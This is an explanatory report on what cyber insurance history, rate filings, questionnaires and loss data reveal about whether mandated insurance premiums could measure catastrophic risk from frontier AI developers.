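# What cyber insurance shows about pricing catastrophic AI risk

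## What an insurance premium can and cannot say about risk

An insurance premium is what a firm pays an insurer to cover certain losses. An insurer that charges a dangerous customer too little loses money in the long run, so the premium ought to contain some information about the danger. Several authors have applied this idea to AI. They propose that the law require frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, to insure against AI catastrophe. A catastrophe here means an AI system causing more harm than its developer can pay for, such as mass deaths or the failure of critical infrastructure. Part of the appeal is that the premium would quantify the danger of the developers' work.

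Under such a mandate, a developer could not legally operate without a policy that met the law's conditions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sketches a version that would apply to a handful of developers and require at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a firm in this line of business. Comments that the Institute for Law & AI published on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) say that insurance gives private parties a reason to measure and predict risk more accurately, but that it probably will not work without liability. If no court would order a company to pay for harm, the company has little to insure.

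Cyber insurance is the closest modern test of the idea. Cyber insurers also started with few loss records, faced losses that strike many customers at once, and encountered attacks by states that they did not want to cover.

### How cyber insurance began

Cyber insurance pays for losses from computer and network incidents. First-party cover pays for the insured company's own losses, such as lost data or income lost while its systems are down. Third-party cover pays for harm the company causes to its customers and others. Policies now cover ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and investigations by regulators, as well as data breaches.

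One insurer was selling a form of cyber insurance in the late 1970s, according to a history that the computer scientist Tyler Moore gave at the Department of Homeland Security's *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012). Banks and blue-chip companies could buy it in the 1980s. More insurers joined in the 1990s and received few claims. Today's market owes more to SB 1386, which California passed in 2002. It was the first American law requiring companies to tell people when their personal information had been stolen. A breach that year at a state data centre, which exposed the records of thousands of state employees, helped prompt the law. According to Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), people who learned of a breach then sued, and companies wanted insurance to cover the lawsuits. The paper cites a 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in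 which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying the people affected.

The notification laws also helped insurers by producing records, which matters more for pricing. At the 2012 workshop, Moore attributed the success of data breach cover to the loss data that had accumulated because companies had to disclose breaches. Companies had no such duty to disclose other losses, and the market for insuring those stayed thin. First-party policies were still expensive and rare in 2012.

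The Department of Homeland Security had called the workshop to find out why. On 22 October 2012 it brought together 60 insurers, corporate risk managers, security specialists, academics, infrastructure operators and officials. The government was more interested in security than in insurance. Moore explained that insurers might offer lower premiums to firms that adopted specific safeguards, and that to do so profitably they would have to find out which safeguards worked. A risk manager could then weigh the cost of a safeguard against the saving on the premium. Insurers also rewrite their policies every year, as Schwarcz and Wolff note, so they looked better able than a regulator to keep up with attackers. The Department held further sessions until 2014. *Cybersecurity Insurance*, a later page by its cybersecurity agency, CISA, still describes the aim as policies that "reward" businesses for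 good practice.

Fire insurance was the model, and the workshop heard a presentation on it from Jason Averill, a fire safety specialist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Investigators record what ignited first in fires, year after year, and the statistics are stable enough for insurers to price from. Averill cautioned that arson, the part of the fire problem that most resembles hacking, makes up only about seven percent of fires and mostly involves unsophisticated juveniles, whereas hackers keep changing their methods and one attack can reach millions of machines. When one participant remarked that insurers pricing cyber risk were "making it up as they go along", an insurer agreed and said they had no other choice. The readout records individual views, since the Department had ruled out seeking consensus, so it is good evidence of what participants hoped for but weak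 evidence that any of it was feasible. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that the hope failed in cyber insurance and would fail for AI.

In theory, two old problems of insurance markets stood in the way of the plan. Moral hazard means that an insured firm has less reason to prevent an accident, because it will not bear the cost. Adverse selection arises when customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. At any given price the riskier firms are keener to buy, so the insurer's customers are riskier than average. Moore did not think either was the main barrier in cyber, although the Department's introduction to the readout lists both among the things that discouraged insurers from entering. Because of these problems, a premium reflects the risk of the firms that chose to buy cover and how they behave once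 they have it, which may be worse than before. A mandate would remove much of the adverse selection, because everyone subject to it has to buy, but would not by itself reduce moral hazard.

### The parts of a premium

Unlike most sellers, an insurer sets its price before it knows what its product will cost, because the cost depends on future claims. It usually starts from the expected loss, which is the average yearly payout on a policy. To calculate this, it multiplies the size of each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results. This works well for an insurer with many similar and independent customers, because the average claim per customer ends up close to the expected loss.

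The rest of the premium is called the loading. One part is expenses, such as salaries and brokers' commissions. A second part pays for capital. An insurer has to be able to pay claims in a bad year as well as an average one, so it holds money beyond what it expects to pay out. That money belongs to investors, who could lose it and want a return for the risk. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Premium Foundations* puts this return inside a term for underwriting profit. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Pricing and allocation*, a chapter of its *Introduction to Capital Modeling and Portfolio Management* (2026), states it separately. With expenses added, and interest and tax left out, the formula is

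P = L + rQ + E

where P is the premium, L the expected loss, Q the capital that investors put up, r the yearly return they require and E the expenses. Insurers may also add a margin for uncertainty when they do not trust their estimate of L. In practice this margin is hard to tell from a higher r.

The share of a premium that is expected loss varies widely. The Casualty Actuarial Society's chapter gives the example of an imaginary insurer that expects to pay 46.6 in claims, could have to pay at most 100, and has investors who want a 15% return. The required premium is 53.6, about 87% of which is expected loss. Claims in this example are large and fairly regular. When losses are large but rare, expected loss can be the smaller part of the premium, because the insurer needs a lot of capital to cover a payout it hardly ever makes. IRMI's *Fair Premiums, Risk Margins, and Solvency Considerations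 in Commercial Insurance Pricing* makes the same point about very large policy limits (the most an insurer will pay under a policy), where expected losses become unstable and the margin has to grow.

### One price, two risks

Suppose a policy with a limit of $100 million costs $5 million a year, and any claim will be for the full limit. The premium is 5% of the limit, a ratio that reinsurers, who insure insurers, call the rate on line. IRMI's glossary entry *Rate on line* defines the inverse as the payback period, which here is 20 years. This doesn't necessarily mean that the insurer expects a disaster about once in 20 years.

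That would be right only if the whole premium were expected loss. If the insurer holds $40 million of capital for this policy, its investors want a 10% return, and expenses are $0.5 million, then $4 million of the premium goes to investors and only $0.5 million is left for claims after expenses.

| | All expected loss | Mostly loading |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $5.0 million | $0.5 million |
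| Cost of capital | none | $4.0 million |
| Expenses | none | $0.5 million |
| Premium | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Yearly chance of a full-limit claim | 5% | 0.5% |

The price is the same in each column, but the implied risk differs by a factor of ten. An outsider who sees only the price cannot tell which column is correct, though the insurer can, or at least knows what assumptions it made.

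Even the $40 million depends on the insurer's other business. A company with many unrelated policies can hold less than the full limit for each, since they are unlikely to all pay out in the same year. An insurer that sold only this policy would need enough to pay the whole $100 million. At the same 10% return, it would have to charge about $10 million, even though the customer's risk would still be 0.5%.

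Claims experience would eventually show which column is right, but this takes a long time when losses are rare. The loss ratio, which is claims paid and reserved in a period divided by the premiums earned in it, should average 100% in the first column and 10% in the second. Suppose five firms each carry this policy for four years and nobody claims. If their risks are independent, the probability of this result is about 36% if each firm has a 5% yearly chance of a claim, and about 90% if the yearly chance is 0.5%. The result favours the lower figure, but not by enough to rule out the higher one.

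Catastrophe bonds show this gap in real prices. Their buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster strikes the insurer that issued them. Unusually, both the price and the modelled risk become public. The trade publication Artemis reported that in late 2025 the insurer Beazley sold cyber catastrophe bonds, one class of which paid investors 10.5% a year and had an expected loss of 2.05% a year. Treating that price as a measure of the risk would have overstated the modelled figure about fivefold.

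Changes over time make it even harder to infer risk from prices. Beazley's 2024 cyber bonds had an average expected loss of 1.15% and paid 12.25%. On the later bonds, by Artemis's figures, the average expected loss was 1.39% and the payment 8.83%. Modelled risk rose by about a fifth while the price fell by more than a quarter. The rating agency AM Best, which Artemis quotes, suggests that investors had charged extra for novelty and were now charging less. That is plausible, but investors may also have doubted the expected loss, which comes from a catastrophe model, a simulation of events that insurers have seldom or never observed. If they did, part of the extra payment reflected their own higher estimate of the risk, and the price later fell partly because they changed their minds about the danger. The published expected losses and payments are not enough to distinguish doubt about the model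 from a dislike of novelty.

Trout reports that cyber premiums typically run from 0.05% to 0.5% of the coverage limit, and that insurers he spoke to would want roughly 6% to 10% for catastrophe cover on a frontier AI developer. These percentages are not probabilities of catastrophe, since much of the charge for such a new risk could be loading on top of expected losses.

### Three kinds of information

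Premiums might reveal three kinds of information about risk, and cyber insurance may be better evidence for some than for others. Firm-level information shows which of two insured firms is riskier. Price-level information shows how risky an activity is as a whole and whether that is changing. Tail information shows the chance of rare and very large losses. These categories and their names are this report's own, not standard insurance terms.

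A premium can reflect how dangerous an activity is without distinguishing between the firms engaged in it. Open Actuarial Textbooks notes that some government flood and health insurance programmes charge every customer the same. If claims rise across such a programme and the price follows, the price reflects the risk of floods or illness in general, not the risk to any one house or patient. Similarly, if an AI insurer charged every developer the same rate, a careful laboratory could not use its premium as evidence that it was careful.

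Premiums can correctly show which of two firms is riskier in a given year but mislead when compared across years. Suppose the insurer in the example has a second customer, identical except that its yearly chance of a claim is 1% instead of 0.5%. If the insurer knows this and needs no more capital to cover it, the second firm pays $5.5 million, only about a tenth more than the first for twice the risk. If investors then accept a return of 8% instead of 10%, perhaps because money is plentiful that year, the riskier firm's premium drops to $4.7 million, which is less than the safer firm paid the year before. Comparing premiums across the two years would suggest that the danger had fallen, even though neither firm's chance of a claim had changed.

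The chance of an extreme loss is the hardest thing to infer from an ordinary premium. When claims can vary in size, even knowing the insurer's own expected loss isn't enough. An expected loss of $0.5 million could reflect a 0.5% chance of losing $100 million or a 10% chance of losing $5 million. A catastrophe bond is more informative because it pays out only on extreme events, but it covers an insurer's whole book of business, so it doesn't show the risk of individual customers.

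Policy terms can also keep the most extreme losses out of the price. An exclusion removes a named cause or kind of loss from cover, and an insurer has no reason to charge for what it will not pay. A limit caps the payout. In 2012, by Moore's account, cyber policies typically had limits between $1 million and $50 million, though a broker at the workshop put the limits for some large clients above $100 million. Under a policy with a $100 million limit, the insurer pays the same for a $10 billion loss as for a $100 million one, so the premium is the same whether almost none or half of the losses expected to reach the limit are that large.

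## How cyber insurers price one firm: revenue, sector and questionnaires

In much of the American market, the formula for a cyber premium is public. States regulate insurance, and to get a licence to sell a product in a state, an insurer must file its policy wording, its questionnaire for applicants, and a rate schedule that sets out how to calculate the premium with that state's regulator. State laws also forbid "unfairly discriminatory" rates, so differences in price between customers should reflect differences in risk. The filings should therefore show what insurers treat as signs of risk in a firm.

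*Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) is the main study of these filings. The researchers downloaded 235 filings made in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017, from a national total they estimated at 2,000 to 3,000. Few filings were complete, and after removing duplicates the researchers had 34 questionnaires and 69 rate schedules. They aimed to collect documents until new ones added nothing, which is a sound way to find out which methods exist but gives a poor measure of how much business each accounts for. The filings also leave out surplus lines insurers, which sell without a state licence and by some accounts provide a sizeable share of cyber cover.

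### From a flat rate to a formula

Nineteen of the 69 schedules charged a flat rate, although four varied it by broad hazard group. In slides on the same research, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues reproduce one insurer's flat-rate calculation for cover against computer attacks. The insurer assumed a 0.20% chance of a claim and an average claim of $49,800, which gives an expected loss of $99.60. It set the price at $153, so that 35% of the premium was loading. Every customer paid the same, so the price did not reflect differences between firms. Insurers aimed flat-rate products at small businesses, for which a longer assessment would probably cost more than the premium.

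The other 50 schedules adjusted a base premium, which usually depended on the firm's size. Of these schedules, 39 took some account of the applicant's answers about security.

Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, extracted the formulas from 26 California filings. All of them multiply a base rate by a series of factors. In one filing the calculation is

price = base rate × deductible factor × limit factor × hazard class factor

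In this filing the base rate is $1,914 for a firm with revenue of up to $10 million and $5,225 for one with revenue between $50 million and $100 million. The insurer multiplies the base rate by factors for the deductible (the part of a loss that the customer bears), the limit and the hazard class, which depends on the firm's line of business. A retailer at the bottom of the higher revenue band, with a $25,000 deductible (factor 0.95), a $1 million limit (factor 1) and a middling hazard class (factor 1), pays $4,964. The same firm would pay about $9,456 in hazard class 4, where the factor is 1.905.

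Insurers do not agree on which sectors are dangerous, or on how to define them. One schedule in the slides multiplies the premium by 0.85 for accountants, farms and builders, and by 1.20 for schools, hospitals and biotechnology companies. Prices rise much more slowly than coverage limits. Woods and colleagues found one insurer that from 2017 offered a $1 billion limit for 56 times the price of a $1 million limit, which suggests that it thought losses of that size were very unlikely.

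Insurers account for a firm's security with one or more additional factors. A California insurer's schedule bases its factor on two questions: whether the applicant has an information security policy, and whether it reviews that policy at least once a year. The factor is between 0.80 and 0.90 if both answers are yes, between 0.95 and 1.05 if only one is, and between 1.10 and 1.20 if neither is. The underwriter, the employee who decides whether to insure an applicant and at what price, picks the exact number. Woods and colleagues report that underwriters have discretion over many of the adjustments for a firm's characteristics, often within a range of 0.75 to 1.25.

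### What security is worth in the formula

Romanosky and colleagues put average cyber premiums at $10,000 to $25,000. This example assumes a firm with a base premium of $20,000, a sector factor of 1.2 and a security factor that can range from 0.85 to 1.15. The last column shows a firm in the same sector with ten times the revenue and average security. Its base premium is 2.73 times as high, the ratio between the two base rates in the filing above.

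| | Best security | Worst security | Ten times the revenue, average security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base premium | $20,000 | $20,000 | $54,600 |
| After sector factor (1.2) | $24,000 | $24,000 | $65,520 |
| Security factor | 0.85 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Premium | $20,400 | $27,600 | $65,520 |

A firm with the worst security would pay $7,200 a year more than one with the best, which is less than the cost of employing one security engineer. With average security, the smaller firm would pay $24,000 and a firm with ten times the revenue would pay about $41,500 more, an increase nearly six times the effect of security. The effect of size varies between filings. In a schedule that sets the base premium by assets, a firm with $1 billion pays 2.2 times as much as a firm with $100 million. Applied to the $24,000 premium, that ratio would give an increase of $28,800, or four times the effect of security.

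On paper, some formulas let security affect the price more than this. A California policy in the slides multiplies together separate factors for security infrastructure, governance and payment card controls. If each ran from 0.85 to 1.15, a firm with the worst marks on all three would pay about two and a half times as much as a firm with the best. Ten times the revenue has roughly the same effect on price.

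Filings don't show whether underwriters use that room, because they contain the permitted range and not the prices that customers paid. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that most insurers price by revenue and sector. That fits with the 39 schedules that include security questions only if the answers usually change the price very little. Woods and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to infer losses from prices. They set every security factor to 1, because its value depended on the underwriter's judgement and they could not reconstruct it. An outsider would find it even harder to infer a firm's security from its premium, because the premium combines all the factors in one number.

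Most of the schedules that Woods and colleagues examined also have no pricing formula for bigger organisations, which have to request a price. These are the companies that most resemble a frontier AI developer.

### How much a firm does and how carefully it does it

Economists who study accidents distinguish an activity level from a care level. In Trout's example of driving, the activity level is how many miles someone drives, and the care level is how cautiously they drive each mile. Revenue is a proxy for activity, since a firm that sells more tends to have more customers, more records and more computers to attack. Sector is mainly a proxy for what a thief could take, and neither revenue nor sector measures a firm's care level.

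Under the illustrative formula, with the sector factors from the slides and the same $20,000 base, an accounting firm with the worst security pays $19,550 and a hospital with the best security pays $20,400. The insurer may well be right to charge the hospital more, because hospitals hold medical records and cannot easily shut down for a week. The premiums could therefore provide some firm-level information, by ranking the two firms correctly by total risk, but anyone who used them to judge which firm is better run would get the wrong answer.

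Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that crude prices are still useful, because premiums that rise with a company's activity would help to slow a reckless race among AI developers. He cites cyber insurance as evidence that such pricing is good enough, since insurers there keep overall loss ratios under control using proxies such as company size and sector. But an insurer that charged every customer the same price could have an equally good loss ratio, provided the price was right on average. Trout accepts that insurers who ignore precautions when setting prices lose an important way to reward them.

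### Why insurers know so little about security

To charge a firm for carelessness, an insurer has to measure it, usually with a questionnaire. The 34 questionnaires that Romanosky and colleagues read had a median of 26 questions, and the longest had almost 70. They covered 118 distinct topics, of which 51 concerned policies and procedures and only 21 concerned technology. Insurers generally asked whether the firm had a given policy, not what was in it. Few asked about the firm's network beyond simple counts, such as how many internet addresses it used, and only one asked what the firm spent on security. Insurers asked in much more detail about the amount and type of data the firm held, which again has more to do with activity than with care.

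A true answer to even a well-chosen question may mislead the insurer. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, in addition to a password. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of a company that uses it but has forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. The company can honestly say that it uses multi-factor authentication, but an attacker who finds one of those accounts needs only a password. Similarly, a firm can honestly say that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. To find such mistakes, the insurer would have to inspect the system repeatedly, because settings change during the policy year.

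Inspection takes technical staff and annoys customers. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, many insurers have stayed with questionnaires because brokers and clients want a light process and will switch to a competitor that offers one. Making insurance compulsory would not remove that pressure as long as customers could choose between insurers.

Insurers could in principle learn from claims instead, since each breach can reveal which safeguard failed. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains why this rarely happens. It draws on interviews with more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators who work out how an attacker got in.

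After a breach, the victim usually calls a lawyer, who hires the investigators. American law protects from disclosure what a consultant tells a lawyer to help the lawyer give legal advice, as well as documents prepared because a lawsuit is expected. Customers who sue over stolen data may therefore be unable to obtain the investigators' findings. A company can lose this protection by showing the findings to outsiders, and it is unsettled whether an insurer counts as one. Most of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed therefore gave insurers no documents and answered factual questions by telephone. One broker described lawyers who presented slides and would not let insurers photograph them. Lawyers increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report.

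Insurers accept not seeing the reports from investigations they pay for because they usually pay for the lawsuit too, and a leaked report could cost them more than they would gain from reading it. Some interviewees added that an insurer that insisted on seeing reports might lose customers. Others doubted that most insurers would know how to use one. An underwriter whose company rebuilt its ransomware model after heavy losses in 2020 admitted basing the new version on their own understanding and not on real data.

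Suppose that a customer who ticked yes for multi-factor authentication suffers a ransomware attack. The insurer knows the answer on the form and how much the attack cost. If it never learns how the attacker got in, it cannot tell whether the safeguard failed or the attacker used an account that did not have it. It therefore does not know whether to cut the discount for multi-factor authentication or ask a better question about which accounts have it.

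Practice was starting to shift when Schwarcz and colleagues did their interviews, mostly in early 2022. They heard of a foreign insurer that refused to pay until it saw the report, and of another insurer that had drafted a clause requiring customers to hand reports over. *Privilege Under Pressure*, a February 2025 briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that some recent federal decisions have made it harder to keep breach documents confidential. This will not necessarily help insurers, because a lawyer who doesn't expect to keep a report confidential has more reason to make sure that nobody writes one.

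### Matching answers to claims

Romanosky (2022), in *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance*, told a government advisory council that insurers did not know which security controls reduced risk the most. He proposed that they combine application forms with claims records to find out. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan has since done this with its own clients in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, which compares companies' answers to its questionnaire with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, Marsh McLennan divided the probability of a claim among companies without it by the probability among companies with it. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to report a claim. Claims here include notices of incidents that caused no insured loss, as well as paid claims.

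The highest ratio, 5.58, was for hardening, which here means using software that enforces secure settings across a company's machines. Tools that restrict administrator rights on individual computers scored 2.92, and patching serious flaws within a week scored 2.19. Hardening's lead was surprising because most insurers had prioritized other controls, including multi-factor authentication.

Multi-factor authentication did poorly unless companies used it widely. Requiring it for remote logins had a ratio of 1.25. Requiring it for administrators' accounts had a ratio of 0.85, meaning that companies that did so reported slightly more incidents than those that did not. Requiring it for remote access, administrators and the most sensitive systems had a ratio of 1.44. This supports what Schwarcz and Wolff say about questionnaires, because the benefit seems to depend on how widely a firm applies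 the control, and a single yes-or-no question would not show that.

The ratios don't measure what each control achieves. Marsh McLennan looked at one control at a time and warns that companies with one control tend to have others, so some of the effect attributed to hardening may come from other controls. The figure of 5.58 also depends on the 4% of companies that lacked hardening software, and a company without something so common may well be badly run in other ways. The ratio of 0.85 for protecting administrators' accounts is hard to believe as a causal effect too. More likely, companies that protect these accounts are often larger and attract more attacks. The study also relies on companies' own answers, and wrong answers would tend to make useful controls look weaker than they are.

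Still, if companies without hardening make more claims, an insurer can charge them more without knowing whether the lack of hardening is the cause. For pricing, then, the data suggest that security factors vary too little between firms. In the worked example, the worst firm pays 1.35 times as much as the best, which is close to the ratio of 1.44 for thorough multi-factor authentication but far below the 5.58 for hardening.

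### Looking at the network from outside

Insurers can also use external scans instead of relying on customers' answers. A scanning company examines the computers a firm exposes to the internet and looks for problems such as software with known flaws or machines taken over by malware. It doesn't need the firm's permission and can repeat the scan as often as it likes. Trout reports that cyber insurers now scan their customers continuously, and that some also have arrangements with large cloud providers, which already hold much of the information insurers want.

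Scans contain some information about risk. Marsh McLennan's *Measuring cyber resilience* describes an analysis of 365,000 companies with security ratings from Bitsight, a scanning firm. Companies with poor ratings had more incidents, and the association was statistically significant. With that many companies, however, even a small difference would be statistically significant, so the result does not show how much information the ratings contain. Bitsight sells the ratings and has promoted the study in its own report, *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics*. A scan from outside also cannot detect much of what matters inside a company, including whether an old administrator account still works with only a password.

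Scanning has clearly changed how some insurers monitor their customers, but there is less evidence that it has changed what customers pay. The filings that Romanosky and colleagues studied end in 2017, and the questionnaires hardly changed over the decade they cover. In 2025, Schwarcz and Wolff still described prices as set by revenue and sector. Trout is more optimistic about insurers in general, but he too credits company size and sector when he explains why cyber insurance is profitable, and he presents scanning as a way to track customers' weaknesses.

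### Discounts and conditions of cover

Insurers have acted most firmly on security by refusing customers. After ransomware losses began to climb in 2019, specialists at Marsh, the broking business of Marsh McLennan, drew up a list of 12 controls, and insurers were more likely to turn down companies that lacked any of them. The list includes multi-factor authentication, tested backups and software that detects intrusions on individual computers. Marsh McLennan now calls these controls a minimum requirement for cover. Trout takes insurers' agreement on some of them as proof that the industry can find safeguards that last.

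Refusing to insure a company that lacks a control has advantages over adding a surcharge. The underwriter has to believe that the control matters but doesn't have to estimate how much. Refusal also protects the insurer from adverse selection, because a company that would rather pay a heavy surcharge than fix its settings is probably hiding other problems. But refusal still depends on how well the insurer checks for the control, and if the check is a questionnaire, the company with the forgotten accounts will pass.

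Conditions also affect what people can learn from a premium. Suppose a breach costs $200,000, the median Romanosky gives, and firms with thorough multi-factor authentication have a 5% chance of one each year. Using Marsh McLennan's ratio of 1.44, firms without it have a 7.2% chance. The expected annual losses are $10,000 and $14,400. An insurer that prices the difference charges the second group at least $4,400 more, so anyone who compares the premiums of two otherwise similar firms can see which is riskier.

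If the insurer instead refuses every firm without the control, all its customers have an expected loss of $10,000 and the gap in prices disappears. Some of those customers may have installed the control only to get insurance. The requirement made them safer, but they pay the same premium as firms that already had the control. Alternatively, the refused firms may all have changed nothing and gone without insurance. The insurer would still charge its remaining customers $10,000 plus loading, although no firm had become safer. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know what the insurer required, how it checked, and what happened to the firms it turned away.

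## How the general level of cyber premiums is set when loss records are scarce

Factors for revenue, sector and security determine only how much more one firm pays than another. The insurer must also choose the base rate that those factors multiply, and total premiums will cover claims only if that rate is high enough. Car insurers can calculate the base rate from a long record of accidents. Cyber insurers have no comparable record because large losses are rare, companies hide many of the smaller ones, and attackers keep changing their methods.

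### Missing, hidden and outdated losses

Verisk's *Everything You Need to Know about the PCS Global Cyber Index Suite* describes a loss database that insurers use, which had recorded only 13 losses of $20 million or more on cyber policies since 2013. Even if the database missed no such losses and the risk stayed constant, the true average rate could, by chance alone, be anywhere from about half to 1.7 times the recorded rate. Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, published in 2019, lists a dozen cyber events from the previous 20 years that each cost the world economy at least $500 million, but only two of them cost insurers a meaningful amount.

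Many smaller losses are never recorded, because breach notification laws cover only stolen personal information. Woods and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of cyber losses and found that none gave separate figures for the cost of ransomware, business interruption, or emails that trick staff into sending money to a thief. The existing data over-represent big companies. Three studies of operational losses found averages of more than $40 million per incident, while the average in another dataset was $7.84 million. Even a complete list of breaches would not be enough to calculate the probability of a breach without a count of the firms that could have appeared on it.

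Old losses also stop being a guide to new ones when attackers change their methods. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2021), from the association of American state insurance regulators, describes how ransomware criminals at first only locked a victim's files, but later also stole data and threatened to publish it. A company with good backups could ignore the first kind of demand but not the second, so claims from before the change would have overstated the value of backups after it. By 2024, according to NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), more attackers were breaking in without malicious software, for instance by deceiving staff over the phone.

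Insurers would collect more large losses over time, and a duty to report would reveal the hidden ones. But attackers would still adapt, so waiting may not help much, because the longer an insurer takes to collect enough losses, the older most of them are.

### The charge for not knowing the odds

An insurer that distrusts its own estimate of the expected loss tends to charge more. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, surveyed actuaries (who calculate recommended premiums), underwriters and reinsurers about this. The paper calls a probability well specified if there are plenty of past data and all experts agree on it, and ambiguous if experts disagree widely and are very unsure. In one example, an accident would cost $1,000. Everybody puts the probability of the first risk at 20%. For the second, one expert says 10%, another says 30%, and the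 insurer trusts them equally. The expected loss is $200 either way, but an insurer that dislikes ambiguity will charge more for the second.

All three groups did so by a considerable margin. Some actuaries wrote their calculations on the questionnaire. One priced a 35% chance of a $100,000 loss at $35,000 when the probability was well specified. When it was ambiguous, the same actuary multiplied by 1.25, labeled this "Conf factor", and charged $43,750. Another, given an ambiguous 1% chance of the same loss, multiplied the expected loss of $1,000 by 100/70 and rounded up to $1,450. The second case is weaker evidence, because an actuary who wanted claims to take up 70% of the premium would do the same calculation for a risk with no ambiguity. Several respondents volunteered that they would rather not insure very ambiguous risks at any price.

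Part of this margin makes business sense. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 independent policies on the risk in the example. If the probability is 20%, it should expect 200 claims, and in about two years out of three the number will be within 13 of that. If one of the two experts is right instead, it will get either about 100 claims or about 300. Selling more policies averages out bad luck but doesn't correct a mistake in the probability, because the same mistake affects every policy.

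Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, found that actuaries recommended higher prices when the probability of a loss was ambiguous, even where the usual economic theory of choice under risk implies that ambiguity should make no difference. They asked actuaries to advise a computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty. In some versions the machines failed independently, and in others either all of them failed or none did. The theory implies no extra charge for ambiguity in the all-or-none case because the whole portfolio amounts to one large bet with a 20% chance of losing. Hogarth and Kunreuther suggest that the actuaries added one anyway because a cautious price is easier to justify to a colleague. They also point to the winner's curse, in which the insurer with the lowest estimate of a risk attracts the most customers, and that estimate is the one most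 likely to be too low.

One method the actuaries used was to multiply the expected loss by 1 + *a*, where *a* is the degree of ambiguity. Hogarth and Kunreuther found nothing in the actuarial literature about how to choose *a*, so an outsider has no standard margin to remove from a premium to recover the expected loss. A premium may also contain more than one margin because, as Kunreuther and colleagues note, an underwriter may not realize that the actuary's figure already includes an allowance for ambiguity. If the actuary and the underwriter each add 25%, the price is 56% above the expected loss before expenses.

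Dietz and Niehoerster (2019) list seven such studies published between 1989 and 2011, mostly with insurance professionals, and report that they consistently found higher prices under ambiguity. But the contracts were hypothetical, so respondents did not risk losing customers to cheaper rivals. Woods and colleagues point out that in real markets insurers may deliberately underprice cyber cover, either to collect claims data or to balance their exposure to natural disasters. The reinsurer Gen Re's *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot* (August 2026) argues that much of the extreme risk from cyberattacks and AI has no known probability and so cannot be priced. The surveys suggest that many insurers will quote a price anyway, based in good part on judgement.

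### Calm, surge and decline

The NAIC collects cyber premiums and policy counts from American insurers every year. Dividing one by the other gives a rough average price.

| Year | Premiums | Policies | Average premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1.89 billion | 2.60 million | $726 |
| 2018 | $2.03 billion | 3.00 million | $677 |
| 2019 | $2.26 billion | 3.31 million | $682 |
| 2020 | $2.75 billion | 4.02 million | $685 |
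| 2021 | $4.83 billion | 3.75 million | $1,288 |
| 2022 | $7.26 billion | 3.91 million | $1,856 |
| 2023 | $7.25 billion | 4.37 million | $1,659 |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | 4.37 million | $1,621 |

Prices were stable until 2020, and some fell. In the filings that Woods and colleagues studied, three insurers had repriced the same policy. One cut its price sharply in 2018, another cut its price by more than 40% after nine years, and the third raised its price slightly.

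Claims were already growing. Trout gives the industry's loss ratio for 2017 as 32.4%. According to NAIC figures, the average for the 20 largest insurers rose from 44.6% in 2019 to 66.9% in 2020, when claims and legal costs exceeded premiums at three of them. Ransomware was the main cause.

Insurers then raised prices quickly. In 2021 premiums rose by 75% while the number of policies fell by 7%, and by 2022 the average policy cost 2.7 times as much as in 2020. That average is a crude measure, since most policies are small additions to other business insurance, and a shift towards larger customers would raise it without any change in price. But it also leaves out some of the increase, because insurers cut the limits they offered in some sectors from $10 million to $5 million, so those buyers got less cover for the same premium. Even so, the loss ratio fell only modestly in the first year of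 higher prices, according to AM Best's *Best's Market Segment Report* (2022).

Prices have fallen since then. The broker Howden, which NAIC cites, estimates that by 2025 they were down 22% worldwide from their mid-2022 peak. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports AM Best's finding that US prices fell for the eighth straight quarter in the first quarter of 2026. Total US premiums rose to $7.5 billion in 2025, but Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) attributes most of the increase to one insurer moving business onshore.

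The loss ratio has meanwhile risen for two years in a row, to 53.0% in 2025. Christopher Graham, an analyst at AM Best, told Reinsurance News that the ransomware surge had pushed prices up immediately, whereas this time prices were falling faster even as the ratio rose. The ratio alone can't show whether the danger has grown, because an 8% price cut with no change in claims would also have produced 2025's rise of 4.3 points. Lawsuits and other third-party claims are increasing, by about 30% on AM Best's figures, and they take years to settle, so the final cost of 2025 may turn out higher. Still, Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026) reports that the business remains profitable and that insurers with plenty of capital are competing for customers. Insurers also had room to cut prices after the increases of 2021 and 2022.

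### Two readings of the ransomware surge

Schwarcz and Wolff blame the surge on insurers' lack of foresight, since they had sold cyber cover for two decades and still did not anticipate what became their main source of claims. Trout blames the pandemic. Staff began working from home on poorly protected connections, criminals exploited people's fear and confusion, and almost no one had predicted any of it. He argues that insurers failed to price pandemics, not cyber risk, and cites as evidence the return of loss ratios and premiums to their earlier levels.

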